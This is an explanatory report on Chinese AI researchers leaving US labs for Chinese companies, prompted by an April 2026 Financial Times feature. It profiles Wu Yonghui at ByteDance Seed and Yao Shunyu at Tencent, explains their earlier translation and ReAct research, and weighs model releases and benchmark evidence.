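# The Financial Times report of April 2026 on Chinese AI researchers leaving US labs for China

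## What did the Financial Times report?

On April 9, 2026, the Financial Times published "China lures home its top AI talent from Silicon Valley", a feature by Zijing Wu on Chinese-born artificial intelligence researchers who leave American companies to work in China. Zijing Wu names four: Wu Yonghui, who left a senior post at Google DeepMind to lead ByteDance's large language model work; Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent; Zhou Hao, who left Google DeepMind for Alibaba; and Roger Jiang, formerly of OpenAI, who founded a robotics start-up in Shenzhen. Three headhunters told the newspaper that they had moved more than 30 US-based researchers to China in the previous twelve months, up from a low single-digit number the year before.

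The rest of the feature mostly explains why researchers are leaving. Chinese companies now pay their best people very well, life in the big Chinese cities is comfortable, industry there puts AI to use quickly, and the United States has become a harder place for a Chinese engineer to settle. The feature ran in a special report on high-growth companies in the Asia-Pacific region, which accompanies a yearly ranking that the newspaper compiles with the data company Statista. Another article in the report, *Asian start-ups evolve to reshape industries with AI*, covers firms that apply AI to logistics, healthcare and construction. This business focus may explain why Zijing Wu writes so much about the speed of Chinese industry. Her feature is based on interviews and does not draw on a sample of researchers.

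### The companies and the work

The US employers are Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, which develops the Gemini models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both build large language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. These models power chatbots as well as agents, programs that carry out tasks for users.

On the Chinese side, ByteDance is best known abroad as the parent company of TikTok. Its AI research department, Seed, started in 2023 and makes the models that run the chatbot Doubao. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models. Alibaba, an online retail and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models, many of which anyone can download.

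None of the feature's four researchers went to DeepSeek, a much smaller company in Hangzhou, but it belongs in any account of Chinese AI talent. Its R1 model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, drew worldwide attention in January 2025, partly because DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, claimed a training cost of only $6 million (Fortune, 2026). DeepSeek evidently surprised Silicon Valley with a team that had mostly never lived abroad. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, examined the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's five main technical papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

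Building a model of this kind starts with pre-training, the most expensive stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. A partner at the recruitment firm Bosi Talent estimated that about a dozen companies in China can keep paying for it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Researchers who specialise in pre-training therefore have few possible employers there. Post-training comes next and teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

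Post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, a person or a program scores it, and training adjusts the model towards attempts that score well. Two of the four researchers worked in this area. Zhou Hao led reinforcement learning for Gemini, according to The Business Times' *归国者* ("The Returnees"), and Jiang worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback for OpenAI's GPT-4, as Xinmei Shen reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer launches robotics start-up, joining race to produce intelligent machines*.

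### The usual path

Even a few dozen departures are news because for decades ambitious Chinese computer scientists took a first degree in China, then a doctorate and a job in the United States, and stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts the share of Chinese doctoral students who historically remained long term at around 90 percent.

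A returnee here is someone who grew up in China, studied or worked abroad, and now works in China. The Chinese nickname for returnees is "sea turtles". According to Mint, the nickname is a pun on *haigui*, the Mandarin term for people who come back from overseas, and also evokes the female turtles that swim back to the beach where they hatched.

The AI researchers among them have similar histories. Tian Yonglong, whom the Financial Times feature does not name, is typical. According to The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team*, he earned a first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a master's in Hong Kong and a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then held research posts at Google and OpenAI before joining Tencent. Yao Shunyu also went from Tsinghua to an American doctorate, at Princeton, and then to OpenAI, according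 to Caixin Global (2026).

A growing number of their younger colleagues never left China. The Greek site InfoCom, in *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), reports a study by the research centre Carnegie China of authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the authors with a Chinese first degree, 69 percent now work in China, up from 57 percent in 2022. That figure includes both people who came home and people who never left. The Financial Times feature also switches between the two groups, so keeping them apart helps when reading its claims.

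### The named cases

The four careers are the strongest evidence in the feature because the people are identifiable, their positions are public, and other outlets describe the same moves. NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China's AGI Push*, for example, covers Wu Yonghui, Yao and Zhou. The four cases establish that Chinese companies can recruit senior people from the best-known American laboratories, but not how often they do. Reporters pick prominent examples, and a researcher who turned down ByteDance and stayed in California would not make the news.

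Wu Yonghui moved to ByteDance in early 2025, according to NDTV, and Jiang left OpenAI in June 2023. Both left before the twelve months the headhunters described, so they are good examples of researchers leaving US labs for China but aren't part of the recent jump.

The feature and the summary by the Vietnamese outlet VietNamNet both refer to Roger Jiang, but some other summaries call the same man Roger Zhang. Jiang is correct. Shen, who wrote about the start-up long before the Financial Times did, drew on Jiang's LinkedIn profile and OpenAI's website. The mistake may have come from translating Korean coverage back into English. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *미국서 복귀하는 중국 AI 인재들*, wrote the name as 로저 장, and 장 can stand for either Jiang or Zhang.

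### What the headhunters said

The count of more than 30 comes from three recruiters who specialise in AI and work in China and San Francisco. (VietNamNet describes them as three firms, SBS as three people.) They know their own placements first-hand, which is useful because nobody publishes a register of such moves.

But a recruiter's count includes only people who went through a recruiter. Companies also approach researchers directly. ByteDance and the video company Kuaishou both had recruiting stands at the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego, according to The Business Times. Universities have their own hiring channels, and founders like Jiang don't need a headhunter. If the three recruiters counted correctly, 30 is a minimum, and the total could be much higher.

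The increase is harder to interpret than the level. Going from a low single-digit number to more than 30 is roughly a tenfold rise, which may be dramatic. But three recruiters' business can also grow because more Chinese companies hire them, because those companies give them more to offer, or because of events in California. Mint reports that Allen Sun, a Beijing headhunter, promptly booked a trip to Meta's home town when the company announced in April 2026 that it would lay off a tenth of its staff. The number therefore reflects recruiting activity as well as researchers' wishes.

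The headhunters' figure also can't show what share of researchers return to China, because it leaves out how many people the three of them approached and how many said no. Sheehan and Zhuang could calculate a rate because they started from a fixed list of 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were working at US institutions in 2019, and looked up where each of them works today.

The same recruiters told the newspaper that pay for the very best AI researchers in China now exceeds the Silicon Valley level after adjusting for tax and living costs. This compares purchasing power, so it can hold even where the Chinese salary is lower at the market exchange rate. The recruiters added that mid-level researchers also feel better off in China because they can afford property and household help. Recruiters see real offers, so their account carries some weight, but they also earn their living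 by persuading people to accept those offers. Mint reports that US companies still generally pay much more than Chinese ones, which differs from the recruiters' account but need not contradict their claim about the top of the market.

### The Tsinghua official and the opinions

An anonymous Tsinghua University official who deals with graduates' careers said that about 20 percent of the university's engineering graduates now apply for doctorates in the United States, compared with about 50 percent before the pandemic. The official is in a position to know, but the figures are round and readers have no document to check them against. They also cover only one university, though a very important one. The figures are for applications, which may have fallen because students expect to be refused visas or because they would rather stay in China.

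The bigger difficulty is that these graduates are not returnees, because they never studied in the United States. The Tsinghua figures are relevant to how many researchers the United States will attract in future, but they are not direct evidence about people like Yao or Zhou, who already had American careers.

Steve Hsu, a professor at Michigan State University, links the fall in applications to better opportunities in China and to US immigration policy. Hsu argues that anyone who works on hardware, especially robotics, has to be in Shenzhen, the southern city where much of the world's electronics industry has its suppliers. The city has at least 100 companies making humanoid robots, and engineers can get a broken part fixed there far faster than in Silicon Valley.

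This is an informed opinion that includes a checkable number, and it is a persuasive account of why a robotics founder like Jiang would choose Shenzhen. But it says little about why the other three returned, since they went to work on language models. For them, Zijing Wu relies on a broader argument, that China is deploying AI across its economy while Silicon Valley debates the ethics. Wu's examples are self-driving taxis in Beijing and AI-based trading in Shanghai. Wu acknowledges that the United States is introducing such things too, but more slowly because of regulation and security concerns. The examples show that Chinese companies use AI, but only the researchers themselves could say whether that drew them home.

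The feature cites Jonathan Zhou as an example of the attractions of daily life in China. Zhou, a Harvard graduate who manages a quantitative investment fund, chose Shanghai for its demanding schools and its safety. He can explain his own family's decision, but he is not a researcher at an AI laboratory, and one family's reasons are weak evidence of why AI researchers move.

Lu Zhang, founding partner of the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Fusion Fund, disagrees, arguing that the United States still has the strongest environment for developing new technology because capital circulates most efficiently there and comparable colleagues and mentors are hard to find elsewhere. Zhang has reason to think so as an investor in Silicon Valley companies, just as a headhunter for Chinese companies has reason to think the opposite. In support of Zhang's view, Zijing Wu reports that Meta had recently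 hired AI engineers from Alibaba. Measuring the net flow would require counting the people who leave China as well as those who move there.

### Which cause matters most?

Zijing Wu suggests that the "push" from the United States may be the most decisive factor. Tension between the two governments and stricter immigration rules have made it very hard to move from a student visa to a green card (permanent residence), and many Chinese engineers in Silicon Valley no longer feel welcome. The subheading, however, puts pay and quality of life first and American hostility in the background, in the version that the Ben's Bites link page reproduces under Wu, *A wave of top AI researchers returned from the US to China*.

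No data supports either ordering. The feature contains no survey in which returnees rank their reasons, and timing alone can't show which reason mattered most, because Chinese pay rose, Chinese laboratories improved and US policy tightened over roughly the same years. Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie China and co-wrote its study of NeurIPS authors, also describes a mixture of push and pull factors, according to InfoCom.

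Individual accounts vary even more. Mint describes returnees and would-be returnees including a pharmaceutical researcher who wanted to be near ageing parents, a bioengineer afraid of gun violence, and a software worker who felt stuck in engineering jobs and was nervous about travelling on a work visa. The last case shows that one person can have several reasons that are hard to separate. Comparing researchers who already hold green cards with similar researchers still waiting for one would do more to separate them. If visa trouble is the main cause, people with green cards should leave much less often.

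## What did Wu Yonghui do at Google, and what does he run at ByteDance?

Wu Yonghui joined ByteDance in February 2025 after 17 years at Google, and by late 2026 he was running Seed, ByteDance's AI research department. The Information, citing two ByteDance employees, reported his move and called him one of the company's most significant outside AI hires to date. Seed has released several generations of models since he arrived, and outsiders have tested some of them, so his case gives some idea of what a Chinese company gains from such a hire.

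### Seventeen years at Google

Wu earned his first degree at Nanjing University and his doctorate at the University of California, Riverside. He finished in 2008 and went straight to Google, according to labindex's online profile *Wu Yonghui (吴永辉)*. From 2014 he worked in Google Brain, the company's deep learning team, Lv reported in *China's TikTok Owner Taps Google AI Expert Wu Yonghui*. Google promoted him to vice president of research at Google DeepMind in September 2023. He was also a Google Fellow, a title Google reserves for its most distinguished engineers.

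The Information calls Wu one of the key researchers in charge of Google's Gemini models, while labindex says only that he took part in their early development. The Gemini 1.5 paper lists him as a core contributor, according to the Taiwanese financial site Anue (2025). The listing confirms that he was closely involved but doesn't show which part of the work he directed.

His earlier work on translation is much better documented, because he was the first of 31 authors on the paper that described it.

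### The translation system

Google used to translate with a phrase-based system, which breaks a sentence into short sequences of words. Researchers could already train neural networks to translate whole sentences, but these were slow, struggled with rare words and sometimes left out part of the sentence. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) explained how they had solved these problems well enough to use a neural network in a product with a very large number of users.

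Their system has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the source sentence and turns each word into a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. The decoder then writes the translation one piece at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, given the source sentence and what it has written so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen pieces gives the probability of the whole translation, and the system searches for a translation that scores well. Today's chatbots also write by predicting one piece after another.

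A third component, attention, connects the encoder and decoder. Before the decoder writes the next piece, attention gives every position in the source sentence a weight. The weights add to 1, and the decoder works from the weighted average of the encoder's lists of numbers. When the decoder is about to translate a verb, for example, most of the weight can fall on the verb in the original. This helps a great deal with long sentences.

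The encoder and decoder have eight layers each, and each layer works on the output of the one below. Deep networks translate better, but they are hard to train. In the team's experience an ordinary stack worked well with four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight. They therefore added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output:

output of layer = what the layer computes + input of layer

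Each layer then only has to learn a correction to what it receives, and the signal that adjusts the network during training can reach the lower layers without fading.

To handle rare words, the team split words into pieces, so that "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud". A vocabulary of 8,000 to 32,000 pieces can spell practically any word, including names absent from the training data. Large language models still read and write text in similar pieces, now usually called tokens.

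Much of the paper is about making the translation system fast. Wu and colleagues placed each layer on its own graphics processor, so one copy of the model took up eight, and they trained 12 copies at once. With these 96 processors, a basic English–French model took about six days to train. The decoder uses its bottom layer to direct attention because using the top layer would have forced the processors to wait for one another. For public use, the team converted most of the arithmetic to 8-bit whole numbers and ran it on Google's own chips, which translated 3.4 times as fast as ordinary processors with almost no loss of quality.

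People fluent in both languages then rated the translations from 0 to 6, using 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each pair of languages. From English to Chinese, the old system averaged 4.04, the new one 4.59 and human translators 4.99. The new system had closed 58 percent of the gap between the old system and the humans, and across the six language directions this figure ranged from 58 to 87 percent. The paper's best-known result, a drop of about 60 percent in translation errors, comes from this kind of comparison, not from a count of individual mistakes.

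The team also tried reinforcement learning to raise the model's score on BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. On English–French, the BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. The team left reinforcement learning out of its tests on Google's own data.

The type of network in the paper was long out of date by 2025, but the experience behind it was still useful. A company like ByteDance still has to spread a huge model over many chips, keep the training stable and make the model cheap enough to run for millions of users. Wu had worked on these problems with 30 co-authors, and the paper doesn't show which solutions were his.

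### The move to ByteDance

Wu reportedly started on February 17, 2025. Lv relayed the date from online rumours, but it fits Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks* (2026), which puts his recruitment in mid-February 2025.

DeepSeek had released R1 only weeks earlier. DeepSeek's chatbot passed ByteDance's Doubao in daily users in late January, according to South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. Liang Rubo, ByteDance's chief executive, told staff that the company had been slow. In September 2024, OpenAI had released a model that reasons in long chains of steps. Liang said, in remarks that Anue reported, that ByteDance saw this was a major change but felt no need to reproduce it at once because a month earlier or later seemed to make little difference.

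An insider cited in Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head* called Seed's language model "merely average" and thought its failure to keep pace with DeepSeek was a likely reason for hiring Wu. This may be only partly right. Persuading a vice president to leave after 17 years usually takes more than a month, so the talks probably began before R1 came out. DeepSeek's success could still have affected how much authority Liang gave Wu.

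According to Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026), ByteDance's heavy spending on computing also helped attract Wu and Zhou Chang, the former technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team. ByteDance budgeted nearly 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for AI in 2026, more than half of it for chips. But computing power explains Zhou's move better than Wu's, because Wu came from Google, which has more of it than almost any other company.

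Zhu Wenjia ran Seed before Wu arrived. Zhu had joined ByteDance in 2015, served as chief executive of its news platform Toutiao and head of research and development for TikTok, and set up the company's first large language model team in 2023. Several team leaders reported to him, including Li Hang, the head of research, and Xiang Liang, who led development of the Doubao model.

After the change, Li, Xiang and Huang Wenhao, a co-founder of the start-up 01.ai, reported to Wu, according to the South China Morning Post, which cited employees with access to ByteDance's internal system. Wu and Zhu both reported to Liang. ByteDance told Pandaily that Wu would concentrate on basic research and Zhu on applying the models. Pandaily nevertheless called Wu the new head of Seed in its headline, while TechNode wrote that Zhu still led Seed and compared Wu's role to a chief scientist's.

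The headline eventually proved right. When Seed reorganised again in August 2026, it put four departments under Wu: pre-training data, reinforcement learning, office products and chat products. The chat department was Zhu's old applications team under a new name, according to a machine-translated notice on the trading platform Webull. If the translation is accurate, Wu now also runs the team that Liang had kept separate in 2025. In October, Seed created an AI safety department, whose head also reports to "Seed head Wu Yonghui", according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】字節跳動Seed成立安全與對齊部門，加強智能體風險防範* (2026).

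Wu still held the post in November 2026. He leads about 1,000 researchers and engineers at Seed, ByteDance's research department, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網) in *字節跳動拚AI代理賽道 擬推出類似Meta Muse的AI助手*. labindex puts the number at about 1,500. The two figures may cover different groups of staff.

### What Seed has released

Seed's language models have improved steadily but have not become the best. Seed1.6 accepts text, images and video and adjusts how long it reasons to suit the question, according to a short entry on Design for Online (2026). *LLM*, ByteDance Seed's own web page, describes the next model, Seed1.8, as a model for agents that carry out complex tasks.

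Seed2.0 followed on February 14, 2026. In ByteDance's own tests, it beat the strongest American models in the comparison, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on many math and visual reasoning problems. It did less well at programming. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models*, Seed2.0 Pro scored 76.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, against 80.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80.0 for GPT-5.2. ByteDance also conceded that the model made up facts more often than its Western competitors. Its main advantage was its price, which was less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.5.

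The next version, Seed2.1, came out on June 23, 2026. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) lists many first places, several on tests that Seed wrote. The most useful result is from Code Arena, where people compare web pages built by different models. A preview of Seed2.1 ranked eighth there. Seed also admits that the model has weaknesses in the most difficult open-ended tasks and in scientific research.

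ByteDance has done much better in video. It launched Seedance 2.0 on February 12, 2026, and the model spread quickly on Chinese social media. Elon Musk replied "It's happening fast" to a post praising it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ByteDance’s new AI video model goes viral* (2026). The model makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds with matching sound and ranked in the top two on the Arena and Artificial Analysis video leaderboards, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Both rankings are independent of ByteDance, which makes them better evidence than anything Seed publishes about itself. In June 2026 the company announced Seedance 2.5, which extends clips to 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 breaks the 30-second barrier for AI video generation*.

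ByteDance's leaders describe the same split. According to Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026), Liang told employees in August 2026 that Seedance was at the technological frontier but that the company would accept a lower place in the model race for now to build a stronger foundation. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, told the AI team in November that it would not catch up with the leading American companies before 2029 or 2030.

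Zhang blamed a shortage of data. According to City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant*, he said Seed's pre-training data was orders of magnitude smaller than that of the top American laboratories. In a speech on December 3, which IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* printed in full, Zhu put the American laboratories' data at perhaps 200 trillion tokens, several times what Chinese companies use. Zhu's smaller gap is easier to believe, because a hundredfold gap would leave Seed with only 2 trillion tokens, very little for a model of this class.

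### How much is Wu's doing?

Wu probably deserves less credit for Seed's work than the attention to his hiring suggests, since some of the most influential projects predate his arrival. In the same speech Zhu listed MegaScale, a system for training on very large numbers of chips that ByteDance built in 2023, and VeRL, reinforcement learning software that it released in 2024 and that many other developers now use. Zhu also mentioned Hyper-Connections, from late 2024, which use several parallel streams to widen the residual connections that Wu's translation team had relied on. DeepSeek later developed Hyper-Connections further for its V4 model.

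Seed's best result in an independent language test may also be mostly the work of Wu's predecessors. The University of Hong Kong's business school tested 36 Chinese and American models on reasoning in Chinese, and Doubao 1.5 Pro Thinking came first with 93 points, just ahead of GPT-5, according to *LLM Reasoning*. The Doubao model seems to be the product version of Seed-Thinking-v1.5, whose technical report ByteDance Seed dates to April 10, 2025, when Wu had been there for less than two months. Jiang, Lu and colleagues found that when the school later tested 37 models on problems that combine text and images, OpenAI's GPT models clearly led and Doubao was only competitive.

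ByteDance also had far more to spend on AI once Wu was there. Its capital spending on AI was 80 billion yuan in 2024, and Zheshang Securities expected 150 to 160 billion in 2025, according to Anue. The extra money would probably have improved ByteDance's models under any research head.

Comparing video with language is more informative because Wu oversees both. If his leadership were the main factor, the two should have done about equally well. ByteDance has an enormous stock of video from its apps, and more than 2,000 people reviewed material for Seedance 2.0, as Cheng reported in *ByteDance sets four AI priorities for 2026*. It has no comparable advantage in text. But ByteDance already owned the videos in early 2025, when Pandaily's insider judged its video model below world-class standard. Something else must have changed over the next year, which could include Wu's management, the larger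 budget, and the work of Zhou Chang, who had come from Alibaba in 2024.

After Wu took over Seed, he spoke with hundreds of researchers, reorganised the research directions and combined separate stores of data and code, according to an article on the brokerage site Futu. These changes plausibly helped a department whose teams had been working apart, although no one has measured their effect.

In 2026 Wu told Seed to release at least one world model, a system that simulates a physical or digital environment, by the end of the year and to measure it against Google's Genie 3. People close to the team told Cheng that Wu had complained repeatedly in meetings about slow progress. By September, Zhang was personally supervising a world model, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance founder joins AI elite in race to perfect world models*.

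Zhang makes other decisions that affect how Seed ranks. In July 2026 he ruled out distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, even if ByteDance fell behind for a while. Zhu explained that distillation raises scores quickly but makes it hard to tell whether a team's own pre-training is any good. If other companies use distillation, part of Seed's gap in language results from a policy set by Zhang, who ranks above Wu.

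### Qiao Siyuan, and where Wu works

A senior hire can also bring in other people. Qiao Siyuan studied at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, finished a doctorate at Johns Hopkins in 2021 and then worked at Google Brain and Google DeepMind. Qiao joined Seed in early 2025, after Wu moved there, and became a core member of its language model team. By November 2025 Qiao had left for Meta, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance’s Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025) and GMT8 Press (2025), which reported the news a day earlier. Neither outlet gives Qiao's reasons or says Wu recruited Qiao, though the order of events suggests a connection.

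Qiao's two moves show a weakness in counting arrivals. A recruiter who had placed Qiao at ByteDance could still report one success at the end of the year, even though Qiao was working for an American company again.

Qiao may not have moved to China, since Seed's language model page also advertises research posts in San Jose and Seattle. Wu may not have moved either. labindex and Tech Buzz China's *WU Yonghui (吴永辉)* (2026) both place him in San Jose, although the latter calls him a returnee. The two profiles are so similar that one may have drawn on the other. Other coverage reports that he returned to Beijing, and the Financial Times feature presents him as one of the researchers China has lured home.

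The conflict over where Wu works remains unresolved. He left an American company for a Chinese one, and ByteDance gained his experience wherever he works. But if he works in San Jose, he isn't a returnee, and the best-known researcher in the feature is someone a Chinese company hired in California.

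## Who are the other named researchers, and when did they leave?

Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent in September 2025. Zhou Hao moved from Google DeepMind to Alibaba in early 2026, and Roger Jiang left OpenAI in June 2023, more than a year before he founded a robotics company. Yao's case is the best documented of the three, and unlike Wu he clearly works in China. At a Tencent event in Beijing in June 2026, he said he usually spends his time in the city's Haidian district, according to a transcript in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026).

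Tencent's Yao (姚顺雨) is a different person from Yao Shunyu (姚顺宇). Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026) reports that the latter moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind that same September.

### Yao Shunyu and ReAct

Yao became known as a doctoral student at Princeton for ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which he developed with six colleagues during an internship at Google. Until then, researchers had mostly treated reasoning and acting separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it can draw only on what it learned in training and often makes up facts. Other systems let a model act, for example by searching the web, without writing out any reasoning.

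Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, combined them. An agent normally chooses each step from a fixed set of actions, A. The team added the space of all language, L, so the agent could choose from A ∪ L, meaning anything in either set. An ordinary action gets a response from outside, such as a search result, and the response goes into the context, the running record that the model reads before its next step. A piece of reasoning, or "thought", gets no response. It only lengthens the record:

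new context = old context + thought

That is still useful, because a model that has written down a plan can follow it.

For factual questions, the team gave the model three actions on Wikipedia. "Search" returns the first five sentences of an article, "lookup" finds the next sentence that contains a given phrase, and "finish" submits an answer. One of the team's examples asks whom Matt Groening named Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, after:

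| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I only need to find Milhouse and the source of his name. | Search: Milhouse | He is a recurring character whom Groening created. |
| 2 | This passage doesn't explain the name, so I should look for "named after". | Lookup: named after | The name comes from President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. |
| 3 | The answer is Richard Nixon. | Finish: Richard Nixon | |

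The team wrote this trace by hand. They put six such examples before each new question, and Google's PaLM model then produced its own traces without extra training.

Results on factual questions were mixed. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require at least two Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4 percent right, slightly less than the 29.4 percent for chain-of-thought. On Fever, a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9 percent and chain-of-thought 56.3 percent. To find out why, the team read 200 of the HotpotQA answers. Made-up facts or reasoning accounted for 56 percent of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's, but ReAct made more reasoning errors and sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Using one method and falling back on the other worked better than using either alone.

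ReAct had a much bigger advantage in tasks with many steps. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as finding a sheet of paper and examining it under a lamp. The best ReAct run completed 71 percent of 134 games, compared with 45 percent for the best run with actions alone. A rival system trained on about 100,000 expert examples for each type of task completed 37 percent. In a simulated online shop, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement 40 percent of the time, compared with 30.1 percent for actions alone and 59.6 percent for expert humans.

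A later paper, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), disputes the explanation for these gains. Its experiments suggest that ReAct does well in games like ALFWorld because the examples closely resemble the task, rather than because the model mixes reasoning with action. Even swapping in synonyms could disrupt the results. This is a serious objection to the idea that a few examples can teach a model to plan, but less of a problem for agents trained to reason and act. Yao and colleagues had already tried such training on a small scale. After training on 3,000 successful traces, a version of PaLM with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) beat every prompting method on a version almost eight times as large.

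According to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026), Yao also proposed Tree of Thoughts, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning and picks the most promising, and worked on SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real software bugs. So he already had a reputation in agent research when he joined OpenAI in 2024. Caixin dates his arrival to June, and VietTimes' *Rời OpenAI về Trung Quốc ở tuổi 27* to August.

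### From OpenAI to Tencent

At OpenAI, Yao worked on Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, and on Deep Research, which gathers information online and writes reports. VietTimes credits him with leading the development of the computer-using agent behind Operator. Dowson Tong, the head of Tencent's cloud business, introduced him in Beijing as having been "involved in" the two products. Tong had reason to exaggerate Yao's role, so his more modest description is probably safer.

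His departure became public in mid-September 2025, when Bloomberg reported that Tencent had hired him. Reports put his pay at up to 100 million yuan, or roughly $14 million. The Daily Star's *Tencent hires top OpenAI researcher* (2025) attributes the figure to sources, while The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI* calls it speculation in the Chinese media. Tencent dismissed it as a rumour on its official WeChat channel but didn't give another figure. His pay is unknown, so the 100 million yuan is weak evidence of what Chinese companies offer, though the denial doesn't show that the package was small.

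The Daily Star describes Tencent as pushing back on reports that it had hired Yao. If it did, it soon changed its position, announcing on December 17 that Yao was its chief AI scientist. In that role he reports to Martin Lau, the company's president. He also heads Tencent's large language model and AI infrastructure departments, for which he reports to Lu Shan, who runs the engineering group. Yao was 27 when he left OpenAI, unusually young for this much responsibility. "It feels great to be back in China," he told a conference in January 2026, in his first public appearance since the appointment (Yu, 2026).

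When Tong asked him in June why he had chosen Tencent, Yao said that AI researchers now have good general methods and that the harder part is finding good problems to apply them to. Tencent has many products and therefore many problems to work on. It also has the tools an agent needs, since an agent can't order a meal without access to a delivery service. This is one of the few public explanations from any of the four researchers, and it resembles the Financial Times' argument about Chinese industry more than its argument about American hostility. But Yao was on stage at a company event, answering a question from a senior colleague, so he was unlikely to mention his salary.

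According to NDTV, he said he personally wanted to build a long-term organisation in China to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at intellectual work. Tencent had denied rumours in May that he was about to quit, according to Yicai Global (2026). In October he sat beside Tencent's founder, Ma Huateng, when the Communist Party secretary of Guangdong province visited the company's headquarters.

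### Hunyuan under Yao

Ma told shareholders in May 2026 that a year earlier Tencent had thought it had boarded the ship, but then found that the ship was leaking. He said the company was now standing on board but couldn't sit down yet, according to IT之家's *马化腾带 28 岁青年与广东省委书记黄坤明座谈* (2026).

Tencent rebuilt its Hunyuan models in early 2026. Under Yao, the company puts more weight on whether a model works in its products and less on public benchmark scores, according to Caixin's *Tencent unveils major AI model update under new leadership* (2026). The Hunyuan team wrote private tests, including one for server-side software and a particularly hard one for software engineering. Engineers also measure how models behave in actual use. With the first rebuilt model, users waited 54 percent less time for a reply to begin, and agents ran stably for up to 495 steps, according to BestHub's *Hy3 Preview*.

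This is reasonable because developers can tune a model to a well-known benchmark without making it more useful, and questions from public tests tend to leak into training data. But outsiders can't check the private tests, so the fairest way to judge Yao's first year is by public and independent results where they exist.

The first rebuilt model, Hy3 preview, came out on April 23, 2026. It has 295 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Its predecessor, Hy2, had more than 400 billion parameters. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of the test that Yao had worked on, Hy2 scored 53.0 percent and Hy3 preview scored 74.4. The article on MEXC that gives these scores ranks Hy3 preview above two Chinese competitors, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, but lists higher scores for both, 77.8 and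 76.8. Hy3 preview had therefore nearly caught up with them. Tencent also chose it to replace DeepSeek's model as the main one in its chatbot, Yuanbao. That decision may be better evidence of the model's quality than the score, since Tencent would lose users if it chose badly.

Tencent then released Hy3 itself on July 6 and a preview of Hy4 on August 28, according to Caixin's *Tencent Unveils Larger AI Model in Bid to Close Gap With Rivals* (2026). Hy4 preview has 770 billion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and can take in more than a million tokens at once. Hy3 could take in only 256,000, according to Willison's *Introducing Hy4 Preview* (2026).

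Tencent's *Hy4 preview*, the model's public documentation, describes a blind test in which 163 of the company's own experts rated answers to 203 engineering tasks. Hy4 preview won 95 of the comparisons against GLM 5.3 (46.8 percent) and lost 82 (40.4 percent). If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about a third of the time. The lead over Kimi K3, 104 wins to 83, is a little more convincing. Tencent specialists had also helped build the training data around their daily work, so the tasks probably suited Hy4. The preview came only 23rd on Code Arena, an outside ranking of web development, according to The News' *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*. A preview of ByteDance's Seed2.1 had reached eighth.

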